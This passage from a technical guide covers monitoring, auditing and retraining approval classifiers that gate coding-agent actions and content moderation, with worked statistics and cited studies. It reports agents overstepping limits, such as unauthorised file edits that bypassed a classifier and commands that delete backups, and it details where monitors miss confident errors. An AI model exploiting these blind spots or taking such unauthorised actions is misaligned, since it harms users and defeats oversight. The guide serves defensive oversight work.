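The label-free measures may do better in practice than in this test. The researchers built the sample so that about half the comments were toxic, so a rise in the base rate could not show up in the share flagged. They also chose the text threshold. A lower one would have caught the change, but we can't tell how many false alarms it would have caused without figures for ordinary fluctuation between batches.

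After an alarm, DriftGuard retrains the classifier on 800 recent labelled comments, chosen mainly because the classifier is likely to get them wrong. The share of toxic comments caught rose from 84.5% to 87.8% on Civil Comments and from 71.1% to 85.2% on DynaHate. When the 800 comments were instead chosen at random, half of them toxic, the share reached 85.0% and 81.7%. The improvement on DynaHate came partly from flagging more comments overall, including harmless ones. The published figures imply that the classifier flagged about 71% of harmless comments after the update, up from 63%.

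A team can monitor specific harms in an agent's actions without waiting for labels, because simple rules can recognise many kinds of risky command. If approved deletions rise from 0.2% to 0.4% of all actions, the overall mix of commands barely changes, but a separate count of deletions doubles. The team can't tell from the count whether those deletions were wrong, so somebody still has to review some of them.

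### Why a steady approval rate reveals little

Operators can easily track the share of actions that the model approves. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one action in a thousand is overeager and the approval model catches 83% of these and wrongly blocks 0.4% of good actions. The table shows what happens to 100,000 actions if the model then gets worse.

| Situation | Overeager actions | Caught | Missed | Good actions blocked | Approval rate |
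|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 100 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 99.52% |
| Model catches fewer than half | 100 | 40 | 60 | 400 | 99.56% |
| Model catches none | 100 | 0 | 100 | 400 | 99.60% |
| Twice as many overeager actions, same number caught | 200 | 83 | 117 | 400 | 99.52% |

Even a complete failure to catch overeager actions raises the approval rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In the last row, misses rise almost sevenfold but the approval rate stays the same. Ordinary changes in false alarms would hide either failure. If the false alarm rate rose from 0.4% to 0.5% while the model stopped catching any overeager actions, the approval rate would fall slightly and the model would seem stricter.

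### Checking approved items

To count misses, people have to check items that the model approved. Other measures can be badly misleading, as Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) show in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy, but doesn't define accuracy. The researchers built a keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million comments from the Civil Comments dataset, 5.9% of which were toxic. The filter made the right decision on nearly 95% of the comments but caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

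Reviewers can measure the filter's precision by checking a random sample of the comments it removed. Recall also requires a sample of the comments it let through:

recall = bad items blocked / (bad items blocked + items approved × share of approvals that are bad)

In this example, 4.1% of the approved comments were toxic. Wei and colleagues consider one in a thousand more typical of a real platform, and at that rate reviewers have to read about a thousand approved comments to find a toxic one.

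The low base rate also makes DriftGuard's alarm less sensitive. Its measure of missed toxic comments rose by 1.2 percentage points in a sample that was half toxic. If 5.9% of comments are toxic, the same loss of recall raises the measure by only about 0.15 points, which is too little to set off the alarm.

An audit of an agent should also sample actions that never reached the approval model. In tests by Ji and colleagues, 51 unauthorised file edits skipped auto mode's classifier, so a sample drawn only from the classifier's approvals would have missed all of them.

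#### How many checks are enough

Suppose 0.1% of approvals have been bad so far, and a team wants to know if the share has doubled to 0.2%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling (80% power). With p₀ for the old share and p₁ for the new one, the usual approximation for the number of checks is:

n = [1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

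The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal quantiles for a one-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. With p₀ = 0.001 and p₁ = 0.002, n is about 8,000.

In 8,000 checks, the team expects eight bad approvals if nothing has changed and sixteen if their share has doubled. If it raises an alarm at thirteen or more, it will detect a doubling about 81% of the time and raise a false alarm about 6% of the time. The formula assumes the team already knows the old share accurately. If the team has to compare samples from before and after, each sample needs about 18,500 checks.

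If the share of bad approvals doubled from about 0.1% to 0.2%, a sample of 1,000 would contain about two bad approvals instead of one, with a 14% chance of containing none. A sample that size would reliably detect only a rise to about 0.55% or higher, more than five times the old share.

At two minutes per check, 8,000 checks take about 270 hours of reviewers' time. A team can spread them over eight weeks, but it will learn of the problem later. If the share doubles halfway through, the eight-week average rises by only 50%. Label-free signals are useful despite their gaps, because an unexplained change in one can prompt a larger audit immediately.

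#### Checking risky items more often

Reviewers find more misses per hour if they concentrate on risky approvals. Their sample can still give a fair estimate of the miss rate across all approvals, as long as every approval has some chance of selection and the operator corrects for the unequal chances. An item with a 1 in 10 chance of selection counts as ten items, and one with a 1 in 100 chance counts as a hundred.

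Suppose a risk score puts 10,000 of 100,000 approvals in a high-risk group, which contains 80 of the 100 bad ones. Reviewers check 1,600 approvals from this group and 2,400 from the rest. They can expect about 13 bad approvals in the first group and, on average, half a one in the second. The estimate for all approvals is:

0.1 × (13 / 1,600) + 0.9 × (0.5 / 2,400) ≈ 0.1%

If bad approvals double in both groups, these 4,000 checks detect the increase about as reliably as 8,000 random ones. Wei and colleagues found a similar reduction of up to half the labels in their simulations. They recommend dividing items by score into groups of equal size, then checking a few from each to decide where more checks would help most.

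The low-risk group needs checks too, because a stale model's new misses may well have low risk scores, and an audit of only high-risk items would never find them. Each bad approval found in the low-risk group counts six times as much as one from the high-risk group, so a single one can change the estimate a lot.

Pinterest samples items in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score. The samples contain 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples of the same size weighted by views alone. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk score much less accurate in a simulation, the confidence interval became 63% wider, but the average estimate changed by less than 0.3%. When they relied more heavily on the score by raising it to the fourth power, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score, because a few low-scored items received very large weights.

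Weighting by views makes the result measure what people saw. For an agent, a team could weight by severity instead, checking approved deletions and uses of credentials far more often than file renames. Its estimates would then be most precise for the most damaging mistakes.

#### Errors by the people who check

When bad approvals are this rare, a few mistakes by reviewers can distort the result. Dobi and colleagues give the relation as:

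measured share = r × true share + f × (1 − true share)

Here r is the share of bad items that reviewers recognise, and f is the share of good items they wrongly call bad. If r is 90% and f is 0.1%, a true share of 0.1% produces a measured share of 0.19%. Reviewers who become slightly stricter can therefore make misses appear to have doubled. Getting a second opinion on every approval that a reviewer calls bad takes little time, because 8,000 checks would produce only about fifteen such approvals. This corrects the good items wrongly called bad, but not the bad items that the first reviewer overlooked.

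Pinterest has a language model label most of its sample, and people check a random subset of its labels. Experts maintain a reference set of labelled items, which *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes as the benchmark for judging the labellers. When the measured share jumps, the company relabels the same items and sends the most influential ones to experts before it accepts the change as real. A team that automates its audit this way should not use its approval model as the labeller, because the model would probably approve the same bad actions again.

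## Running the human review queue

Random audits compete for reviewers' time with appeals, user complaints and cases the classifier can't settle. Operators usually send all of these to a review queue, where people decide them one at a time. The verdicts later become training labels, so what enters the queue also limits what the next version of the classifier can learn.

On a large platform, people can check only a tiny part of the traffic. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for spring 2023: 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer.

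### How items reach reviewers

Many moderation systems use two score thresholds to choose items for review. The system removes posts above the upper threshold, leaves up those below the lower one, and sends the rest to human reviewers. Reviewers then spend their time on uncertain cases, but their labels cover only a narrow band of scores. If half the items in that band are bad, a model trained on them as if they were ordinary traffic will greatly overestimate how common bad items are overall.

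An unsure model is also not the only good reason for a review. Lykouris and Weng start from what the operator loses by letting the model decide alone:

expected loss without review = the smaller of (expected harm if allowed) and (expected benefit lost if blocked)

Suppose half the commands of one type do 1 unit of harm and the other half do 1 unit of good. Allowing or blocking them all loses an average of 0.5 units per command compared with deciding each one correctly. In a second type, nine in ten commands do 5 units of good and one in ten does 20 units of harm. Allowing them all is the better default, but it still loses 2 units per command. Reviewing a command of the second type is therefore worth four times as much, even though a well-calibrated model would give it a 0.1 chance of being harmful and a queue for uncertain scores would probably leave it out.

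User reports cover harm that people notice and object to. The user of a coding agent may report a deleted file within the hour but never find out about a leaked password. Appeals come only from people whose items the classifier blocked, so they can show false alarms but not misses. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, Meta trained its moderation models partly on reviewers' past decisions on appeals. Those appeals include nothing the earlier system let through.

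Cases from an approval model reach human reviewers by similar routes. When auto mode hands a decision to a person after repeated blocks, the case resembles an appeal. Drexler's rule that an agent should ask when the model is unsure selects cases by score. Neither route will bring reviewers an action that the model confidently approved.

A random sample represents all traffic, but nearly all the items in it are harmless. Operators therefore need several routes into the queue, and should record with each label how the item got there. They know the chance of selection for random draws and can set it for score-based ones, so they can correct for it by weighting. They can't do the same for complaints and appeals, because they don't know how likely any given person was to make one.

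### Why confident misses never become training data

Suppose a coding agent starts using a clean-up command that also deletes backups. It runs the command 40 times a day, and the approval model scores it at 0.02 each time. That score isn't near the threshold, so the score-based route leaves the command out of the queue. Nobody appeals because the model didn't block it, and nobody complains until they need a deleted backup. The queue's labels therefore include no example of the command. When the team retrains the model on those labels, the new version probably scores the command at 0.02 again, and the next queue leaves it out too.

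The team can make this worse by labelling every unreviewed approval "good". In a month, that would add 1,200 examples that teach the model to approve the command. Testing on reviewed items won't reveal the problem, even with weighting, because an item with no chance of review never appears in the sample.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies how this trap can develop from a few lucky results. In its setup, a language model answers questions, and a system either accepts each answer or sends the question to an expert. The system learns whether an answer was right only if the expert reviews it, so it has to estimate the model's accuracy at each confidence level from those reviews. If the true accuracy at one level is 60%, there is a 22% chance that the first three reviewed answers are all correct. A system that then estimates the accuracy at 100% will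 stop asking the expert about that level and get no more labels to correct its estimate, and 40% of the answers it accepts at that level will be wrong.

Saketos and colleagues tested such a "greedy" system in 100 runs of 100,000 questions each. They measured how much more it lost than a system that knew the true accuracies would have, counting each wrong answer as 1 unit. With one small model on a set of mathematics questions, this extra loss ranged from 11 to 10,658 units across runs. It was higher in runs where the system asked the expert less often.

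Their remedy is to act on the lowest accuracy consistent with the labels. At the usual 95% confidence level, three correct answers out of three are consistent with a true accuracy as low as about 37%, so the system keeps requesting labels. After 30 out of 30, the lower limit is about 90%. On the same mathematics questions, this cautious method lost 299 units on average, compared with 1,141 for the greedy one.

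Caution alone doesn't protect against drift, however. The experiments assume that accuracy at each confidence level never changes. Once the cautious system has enough good labels for a level, it can stop requesting reviews at that level too, and would then miss a later decline in accuracy. Some reviews therefore have to continue even where the model has a good record.

High confidence can also be a poor guide from the start. In one test, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered each medical exam question 20 times. Even when all 20 answers agreed, they were right only 79% of the time. Larger models may do better, but an operator can find out only by checking some of their confident decisions.

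Meta's AI removes posts from review queues when it is "highly confident" that they break no rules, according to the company's integrity report for early 2025, quoted in Madhyamam's *Meta may replace human risk reviewers with AI for faster product rollouts*. Meta's stated aim, also quoted by the public radio station WYSU (2025), was to let reviewers concentrate on content more likely to break the rules. This is a sensible use of reviewers' limited time if a random sample of the posts taken out of the queue still goes to a person. Meta labels samples of content to measure how common violations are, so it may find some of the violations that the AI confidently cleared.

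### Dividing 2,000 reviews a day

Suppose an approval model makes 50,000 decisions a day, and five reviewers can check 400 each. Together they check 2,000, or 4% of the total. The team might divide them like this:

| Source of cases | Reviews a day | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from all decisions | 500 | Measuring misses and finding unfamiliar ones |
| Uncertain scores and high-stakes actions | 800 | Improving difficult decisions |
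| Blocked actions and appeals | 400 | Finding false alarms |
| User reports and incidents | 100 | Repairing harm that someone noticed |
| Second reviews and test cases | 200 | Measuring reviewers' own errors |

If reviewers work every day, the 500 daily random draws give 3,500 audits a week. At that rate, the roughly 8,000 checks needed to detect a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% in the earlier example take 16 days. The draws cover 1% of decisions, so they would include the backup-deleting command about three times a week. If a reviewer recognises one of these, the team can search the logs for the rest.

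Lykouris and Weng argue against setting aside a fixed share of reviewers for labelling, because it can't adapt to changing traffic and may waste capacity. Their algorithm prioritises posts whose labels would most improve future decisions, but lets only one such post wait at a time. This suits a system in which the mix of posts changes but the harmfulness of each type does not, as their model assumes. The argument is weaker when the correct answers can change. After a policy change, an algorithm that already has enough labels for a type of command won't select it for checking again, while a random draw will still include it.

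The most doubtful number in this example is 400 reviews per person per day. In an eight-hour day, that allows 72 seconds for each. At two minutes per review, the five reviewers would complete only 1,200 a day, and 500 random audits would take over 40% of their time.

### Backlogs and late labels

If the thresholds for sending cases to human review are fixed, the number of cases sent will vary. Suppose the team can review 800 uncertain cases a day, but the agent's new tools raise the number to 1,000. The backlog grows by 200 a day and reaches 5,600 after four weeks. If reviewers take the oldest cases first, a new case then waits seven days. If arrivals drop back to 800, the backlog stays the same size, and labels keep arriving a week late until the team adds reviewers or sends fewer cases.

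A late verdict on a social media post may prevent little harm, because most people see a post soon after it appears, but it may still be useful as a training label. When an agent has to wait for a verdict before acting, a backlog holds up its work. If the agent has already acted, the reviewer can at best ask someone to undo the action.

Lykouris and Weng propose using the queue's length to decide which posts enter it. The system sends a post to reviewers if the expected loss without review outweighs the extra delay for other posts. It estimates that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting, so as the queue grows, a post needs a higher expected loss to enter. Saketos and colleagues tested how much it matters to account for the queue, using an expert who completed, on average, one review for every five questions. Two methods that ignored the queue kept it full 41% to 56% of the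 time and had over 200 times the avoidable loss of the best method that accounted for it.

Random audits are easy to cut when reviewers fall behind, since no user is waiting for the result. But busy days may well be when something has changed, such as the type of attack or the version of the agent. If the team skips audits on those days, its estimate of the miss rate will reflect only the quiet days. It is safer to draw the audit sample when the model makes its decisions and to reserve reviewers' time for it, even if less important uncertain cases then go unreviewed.

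The order in which reviewers take cases also affects the labels. If they always take the newest case, most delays stay short, but some older cases may never get a verdict. If reviewers also tend to postpone difficult cases, the training data will contain too many easy ones. The team should therefore monitor the age of the oldest unreviewed case as well as the average delay.

### When reviewers disagree

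Having a second person judge some items without seeing the first verdict gives a rough estimate of how often reviewers are wrong. If each reviewer errs on a share e of the items, independently of the other, the share on which they disagree is:

d = 2e(1 − e)

If two reviewers each make independent errors on 10% of approve-or-reject decisions, they disagree on 18% of items and are both wrong on 1%. The 1% figure is too low if they tend to make the same mistakes, for example because neither can see what a command will delete.

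A third reviewer can settle a disagreement caused by one reviewer's mistake. Voting is less useful when disagreements concentrate in one category, because the policy text is probably unclear. If half the reviewers think "clean up my branches" covers branches that colleagues also use, a majority vote produces a label but leaves the next reviewer with the same problem. The policy's owner should decide the case and add it to the text.

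Cases where a reviewer and the model disagree are worth rechecking, and so are some cases where they agree. If the team rechecks only the disagreements, it will fix reviewers' errors when the model was right but miss the errors that the model shares. The corrected labels will then make the model seem more accurate than it is.

### YouTube in 2020

Covid-19 forced YouTube to run much of its moderation without reviewers. Normally, software flags videos and people check many of them. Reviewers clear millions of flagged videos each quarter, and their verdicts help train the software, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). With most reviewers at home, YouTube chose to let software remove more videos without a check, rather than remove only what the remaining staff had time to check. It knew that this would mean removing more videos that broke no rules.

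The Jakarta Post's *YouTube video removals soar as software enforces rules* (2020) reports that YouTube removed slightly more than 11.4 million videos in the second quarter of 2020. That was about twice as many as in the first quarter. Removals more than tripled in violent extremism and child safety, where YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives the number of appeals, and The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* gives the number of reinstatements.

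| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Appeals rose roughly in line with removals, so their number alone is weak evidence of how accurate the removals were. The doubling of the appeals' success rate is better evidence that removals had become less accurate, although the extra staff YouTube had assigned to appeals may also have affected the outcomes.

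The error rate is unknown. Reinstated videos made up about 1.4% of removals, but creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals, so many other mistakes may have gone unchallenged. About half of the appeals succeeded, but that share can't be applied to all removals, since people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal. Reviewing a random sample of the removed videos would have provided an estimate of the error rate.

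YouTube limited the damage by not issuing strikes (penalties against a channel) for most removals that no person had checked. It also brought moderators back later that year, according to YouGov's *YouTube brings back human moderators*. A team that temporarily loses its reviewers could similarly let an approval model block actions but not take further steps, such as revoking the agent's access.

### Meta in 2026

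Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside vendors as it introduced more advanced AI systems over the next few years. It would deploy each system only after that system had consistently performed better than existing methods. The vendors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In early tests, the AI systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. People would still play a key role in the riskiest decisions, including appeals against disabled accounts.

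By June, Meta had replaced people with large language models for about half of review requests, and it aimed to reach at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. Wallace (2026) cites these figures from the Financial Times in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*. Some employees warned that the company was moving too fast with too little oversight. heise online reports that staff also criticised a lack of adequate performance measures, which Meta denied.

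Users' experiences of appeals did not always match the March announcement. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026) describes an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers that lost its accounts over a fraud accusation. An automated process rejected its appeal and ruled out another review. Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts The New York Times asked about. If so, these cases aren't evidence against the new models, but they still show what can happen to a wrongly blocked user who can't reach a person.

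In October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Meta admitted that its automated protections had made a mistake, but blamed network security systems that had detected bursts of automated reading. In Brazil's presidential election, Meta told the electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Keeping that promise requires spare reviewers, because reviewers whose queue is always full can't guarantee a fast verdict on an urgent case.

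In November, Meta employees told The Guardian that the systems handled nuance poorly, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts they shouldn't have. In *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Dupré (2026) reports that the employees described "skeleton teams", some with only half or two thirds of their former staff. One employee said it had become much harder to get help with a nuanced case. Meta replied that, on average, its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules and find 10% more actual violations.

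Meta's figures and the staff accounts could both be true. If human reviewers would wrongly remove 100,000 posts in a month, models that made 13% fewer mistakes would still wrongly remove 87,000. The staff accounts are second-hand and give no error rates. Meta's averages could hide a decline in some languages, and they don't show how hard the errors are to reverse.

Withdrawing reviewers also reduces the supply of new human labels. If models take on 90% of the reviews in a category and the total stays the same, people produce only a tenth as many verdicts there. Meta can still keep its models current if it chooses carefully which cases people review and includes enough random ones. If it mostly sends people the cases its models score with low confidence, it will get few labels for the cases they get wrong with high confidence.

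Meta's statement gives no details of how it decided which verdicts in its comparison were mistakes. To find that a model makes fewer mistakes than reviewers, a company needs to check both against answers that are more reliable than an ordinary reviewer's.

### Whether human verdicts should be the standard

Evidence from coding agents suggests that quick human approvals are a very poor standard. For a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for coding sessions. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

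Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped the command, from which the other numbers follow:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A team that treated the testers' clicks as the correct answers would have counted 800 of the classifier's 937 correct blocks as false alarms.

The right-hand column is just as worrying for audits, because the testers did worst on the commands where human review was most needed. They stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands that it blocked.

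The testers also stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue or habit is a likely explanation, but each tester received only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start.

Anthropic sells the product that did better in this study. The testers worked in a test environment, with none of their own code or projects at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Developers protecting their own production systems may be much more careful, but even at four times the testers' rate they would stop only 54% of the dangerous commands. The published comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how many good commands the testers or the classifier would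 have blocked.

Data from real use show a similar pattern. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users had mostly chosen the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

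These results are a reason to distrust quick clicks, but they don't justify treating the classifier's decisions as correct. The classifier applies a policy that people wrote, and it can't detect by itself when they change their minds. The testers presumably didn't want a destructive command to run, but most of them probably hadn't read it closely. A label should record what they would have decided if they had.

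### Labels worth collecting

Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission requests, so people do seem to examine some requests more closely than others. Plans may be wrong more often, but they are also easier to judge than isolated commands because they describe what the agent is trying to achieve. A useful label for an approval model comes from someone who can see the user's instruction, the relevant permissions and an account of the action's effects. The reviewer should also know who owns the affected files or jobs, or be able to ask. If this information is missing, "can't tell" is a better label than a guess.

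Reviewers should decide before they see the model's verdict, because otherwise they may just agree with it. They should also name the rule they applied, so that the team can find the affected labels when that rule changes.

Approvals and refusals that users give during their own work are still worth keeping, but refusals deserve more trust. A refusal means the user interrupted their work to stop something, so it is a good candidate for a careful second review. An approval may be a reflex, so the team should leave it out of the training data unless a reviewer confirms it.

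Even dedicated reviewers can lose concentration. Testers stopped only 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts, and the earlier example involves 400 reviews a day. Dedicated reviewers may do far better, since reviewing is their main task, but a team can measure this by mixing known bad actions into the queue. With four test cases per reviewer per day, five reviewers would see 140 a week. If they caught only half of them, each bad approval found in the random audit would represent about two actual bad approvals. The test cases have to resemble real ones, and the team has to exclude them from its counts.

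The result can also show whether reviewers should slow down. At five minutes per case, the five reviewers would complete 480 cases a day instead of 2,000. If that raised the share of bad actions they recognise from the testers' 13.6% to 90%, they would find about 60% more bad actions. If they already recognised half at the faster pace, slowing down to reach 90% would cut the number they find by more than half, though their labels would be more reliable.

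## Deciding when to retrain and on which data

New labels from the review queue improve a classifier only after its operator retrains it or edits its instructions. The operator can do this on a fixed schedule, when a monitor raises an alarm, or continuously as labels arrive. A model that is retrained too rarely goes stale, but each retraining uses reviewers' time and computing power and may introduce new errors.

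### Retraining on a schedule

Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026), in *From Competition to Collaboration*, tracked a classifier for 52 weeks with and without scheduled retraining. It predicted which new questions on five Stack Exchange sites would attract many views. Their measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that the classifier ranks a random popular question above a random unpopular one, so guessing scores 0.5. A classifier trained once, on three months of questions, started at about 0.76 and fell below 0.45. With retraining every 13 weeks on all the data so far, the score mostly stayed between 0.65 and 0.70 and rose to around 0.80 at each retraining.

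The size of those jumps suggests that 13 weeks was too long to wait, since the classifier lost much of each improvement before the next retraining. It got worse because readers' interests changed, for example to questions about new AI tools, and not because anyone was trying to fool it. Popularity probably changes faster than people's views on which actions an agent may take, so these figures are a poor guide to how often an approval model needs retraining.

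### A rule for the interval

An operator can estimate a suitable interval from two numbers. Suppose that the daily loss from a model's errors grows by k for each day since training, and that one retraining costs C, including labels, computing and testing. If the operator retrains every T days, the extra errors lose kT/2 a day on average, and retraining adds C/T a day:

average daily cost = kT/2 + C/T

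This is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives:

T = √(2C/k)

With C = $8,000 and k = $40, T is 20 days and the average daily cost is $800. If decay is ten times faster, T falls to about 6 days.

The estimates can be rough. Retraining every 10 or 40 days would cost $1,000 a day, only 25% more than the best interval. An estimate of k that is four times too high only halves the interval, because of the square root.

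Developers can estimate k from a time-ordered test. Suppose that 50 of the approval model's 50,000 daily decisions are about overeager actions, and that each miss does $1,000 of damage on average. If the miss rate rises by 0.08 percentage points a day, k is $40.

The team can also apply the rule without fixing the interval in advance, by retraining once the extra losses since the last training add up to C. In the example, the losses reach $8,000 on day 20, and they would reach that total sooner if decay sped up.

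*Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) instead proposes retraining when the expected loss from waiting one more period exceeds the cost of retraining. With a one-day period, this rule would delay retraining until day 200 in the example, because it ignores the losses a fresh model would prevent after its first day. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) avoids this problem by adding up the costs of staleness and retraining over a whole schedule.

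Sometimes the best schedule contains no retraining at all. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, prove an upper limit on the number of retrainings in the best schedule over n periods:

number of retrainings ≤ n − √(α/L)

Here α is the cost of retraining divided by what the operator would lose if every decision in one period were wrong. L is the most the error rate can change when the training data is one period newer. Suppose a model makes 100,000 decisions a month, each error loses $1, and retraining costs $8,000, so α is 0.08. If L is 0.05 percentage points, the limit for a year is below zero, and the operator shouldn't retrain that year. If L is one percentage point, the limit is nine, which rules out monthly retraining but otherwise does little to narrow down the best interval.

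### Where the rule fails

The rule assumes that losses grow steadily. Suppose that three days after training, the agent gets a new tool whose misuse adds $2,000 of losses a day. Waiting until the scheduled retraining on day 20 would add $34,000 in losses, more than four times the cost of retraining immediately.

Late labels are a different problem. If the newest trustworthy labels are D days old, even a freshly trained model is already D days out of date, and the average daily cost becomes:

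k(D + T/2) + C/T

The best interval is still 20 days, but a 30-day delay adds $1,200 a day, more than the $800 the team was paying in total. More frequent retraining can't recover that money, so the team should work on getting labels faster.

Such delays are realistic. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta gets expert labels. Policy staff first label a few hundred examples. Expert reviewers then train for a couple of months before producing a few hundred labels a week. Each round of corrections adds several weeks.

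Rare but severe misses make k hard to estimate. Suppose the daily chance of a $1 million leak rises by 0.004 percentage points for each day since training. That alone makes k $40, yet the chance of a leak in any 20-day cycle is below 1%. A team that estimated k from the damage so far might get zero for years and conclude that it never needs to retrain. It would get a better estimate by testing the model on constructed leaks and multiplying the rise in misses by the damage each leak would do.

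### Retraining after an alarm

Alarms could prevent unnecessary retraining. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared two alarms with a fixed schedule in 3,933 runs on simulated data, network-intrusion records and loan defaults. One alarm went off when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and the other used ADWIN, a statistical test for changes in the error rate. Each policy had a limited number of retrainings, and each new model took effect only after a delay.

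For models that stayed frozen between retrainings, the schedule beat both alarms after sudden and gradual changes, with accuracy 8.6 to 16 percentage points higher on the simulated data. The error threshold used most of its retrainings on random fluctuations before the real change. ADWIN tended to miss gradual changes and left many of its retrainings unused.

The alarms did better than scheduled retraining only under recurring drift, perhaps partly because of the test's timing. The simulated data switched between two patterns every 1,000 steps, and scheduled retraining ran every 500, 1,000 or 2,000 steps. Many scheduled retrainings therefore fell exactly on a switch and fitted the model to the pattern that had just ended. An operator whose traffic follows a weekly or monthly cycle could also end up retraining just as the pattern changes.

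Dasari's test gave the alarms a large advantage because the correct label arrived straight after every prediction, but it also put them at a disadvantage because every stream contained a change. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a preregistered study, also tested streams without harmful drift. On the stream with no drift, the alarm system never retrained, while the schedule retrained three times unnecessarily. When the language changed in a way that barely affected the model, the alarm system's cost per item was about 14% lower than the schedule's. With the other two kinds of drift, the alarm system reacted too late and too little, and the schedule had the lower cost.

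Rare events can also make drift alarms unreliable. In Dasari's test on card payments, 3.5% of which were fraudulent, the error rate fluctuated so much that false alarms triggered all of ADWIN's retrainings in 51 of 54 settings. Overeager actions may be much rarer than fraud was in that dataset. Regol and colleagues add that drift alarms don't factor in the cost of retraining, so relying on them leads to retraining far too often when it is expensive.

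Delany, Cunningham and Tsymbal (2006), in *A Comparison of Ensemble and Case-Base Maintenance Techniques for Handling Concept Drift*, reject alarms based on the error rate for spam filters, because by the time the rate has risen, users have already received spam or lost legitimate mail.

An alarm based on disagreement between classifiers can go off before errors are confirmed. Chinavle and colleagues used five classifiers to detect spam blogs and checked their agreement after every 100 blogs, 14 times in all. They compared retraining all five at every check with retraining only those whose agreement with another classifier had dropped by more than 5% of its original value. The table counts each retraining of one classifier separately.

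| Classifiers retrained | Retrainings, own labels | Accuracy, own labels | Retrainings, true labels | Accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93% | 0 | 93% |
| Only the one that disagreed most | 6.8 | 94.9% | 7 | 95.1% |
| All that disagreed | 17.6 | 95.0% | 14.75 | 95.9% |
| All five, every time | 65 | 95.1% | 65 | 96.4% |

"Own labels" are the classifiers' combined verdicts, used as the correct answers. With these labels, about a tenth of the retrainings brought nearly all of the improvement. With true labels, the full schedule had a clearer lead, so fewer retrainings were nearly enough partly because the classifiers' own labels were poorer.

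The experiment also made the operator's task easier than usual. The classifiers had learned from 2005 blogs, and the researchers presented the 2006 blogs in random order, so the data changed suddenly once and then stayed stable. If spammers had kept changing their methods, the alarm would have had to trigger more retrainings.

For most teams, a schedule is the safer default, with an audit after any alarm to decide whether to retrain early.

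### Continuous updating and the model's own verdicts

In Dasari's tests, a model that updated after every labelled example hardly benefited from full retraining under any policy. But this was a simple linear model that received a correct label after every prediction. An approval model gets trustworthy labels for only a small share of its decisions, often days later.

The model's own verdicts are a free substitute for human labels. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector for jailbreaks, prompts that trick a language model into answering harmful requests it would normally refuse. Their data contained 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month and never retrained missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

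The researchers then retrained the detector every week on all the data so far, using its own verdicts as labels for the new prompts. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period. Weekly retraining with true labels for every prompt did no better, and a detector that was never retrained caught 95.8%. In the final month, monthly retraining worked as well as weekly. The cost rule gives a similar interval. If the approval model's miss rate rose as slowly as this detector's, by about 0.02 percentage points a day, k would be $10 and T would be 40 days.

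Self-labelling worked because each week's jailbreaks resembled earlier ones, so the detector labelled nearly all of them correctly and learned a few more variations with each retraining. The data made this easier than it might be in practice, since about three quarters of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates. The researchers combined these templates with different harmful requests and sampled them according to their popularity on a jailbreak-sharing website. They also assumed that attackers didn't try to evade the detector.

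Piet and colleagues looked for the method's limits by giving it less data or retraining less often.

| Initial human labels | Retraining | False alarm rate | Never retrained | True labels | Own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
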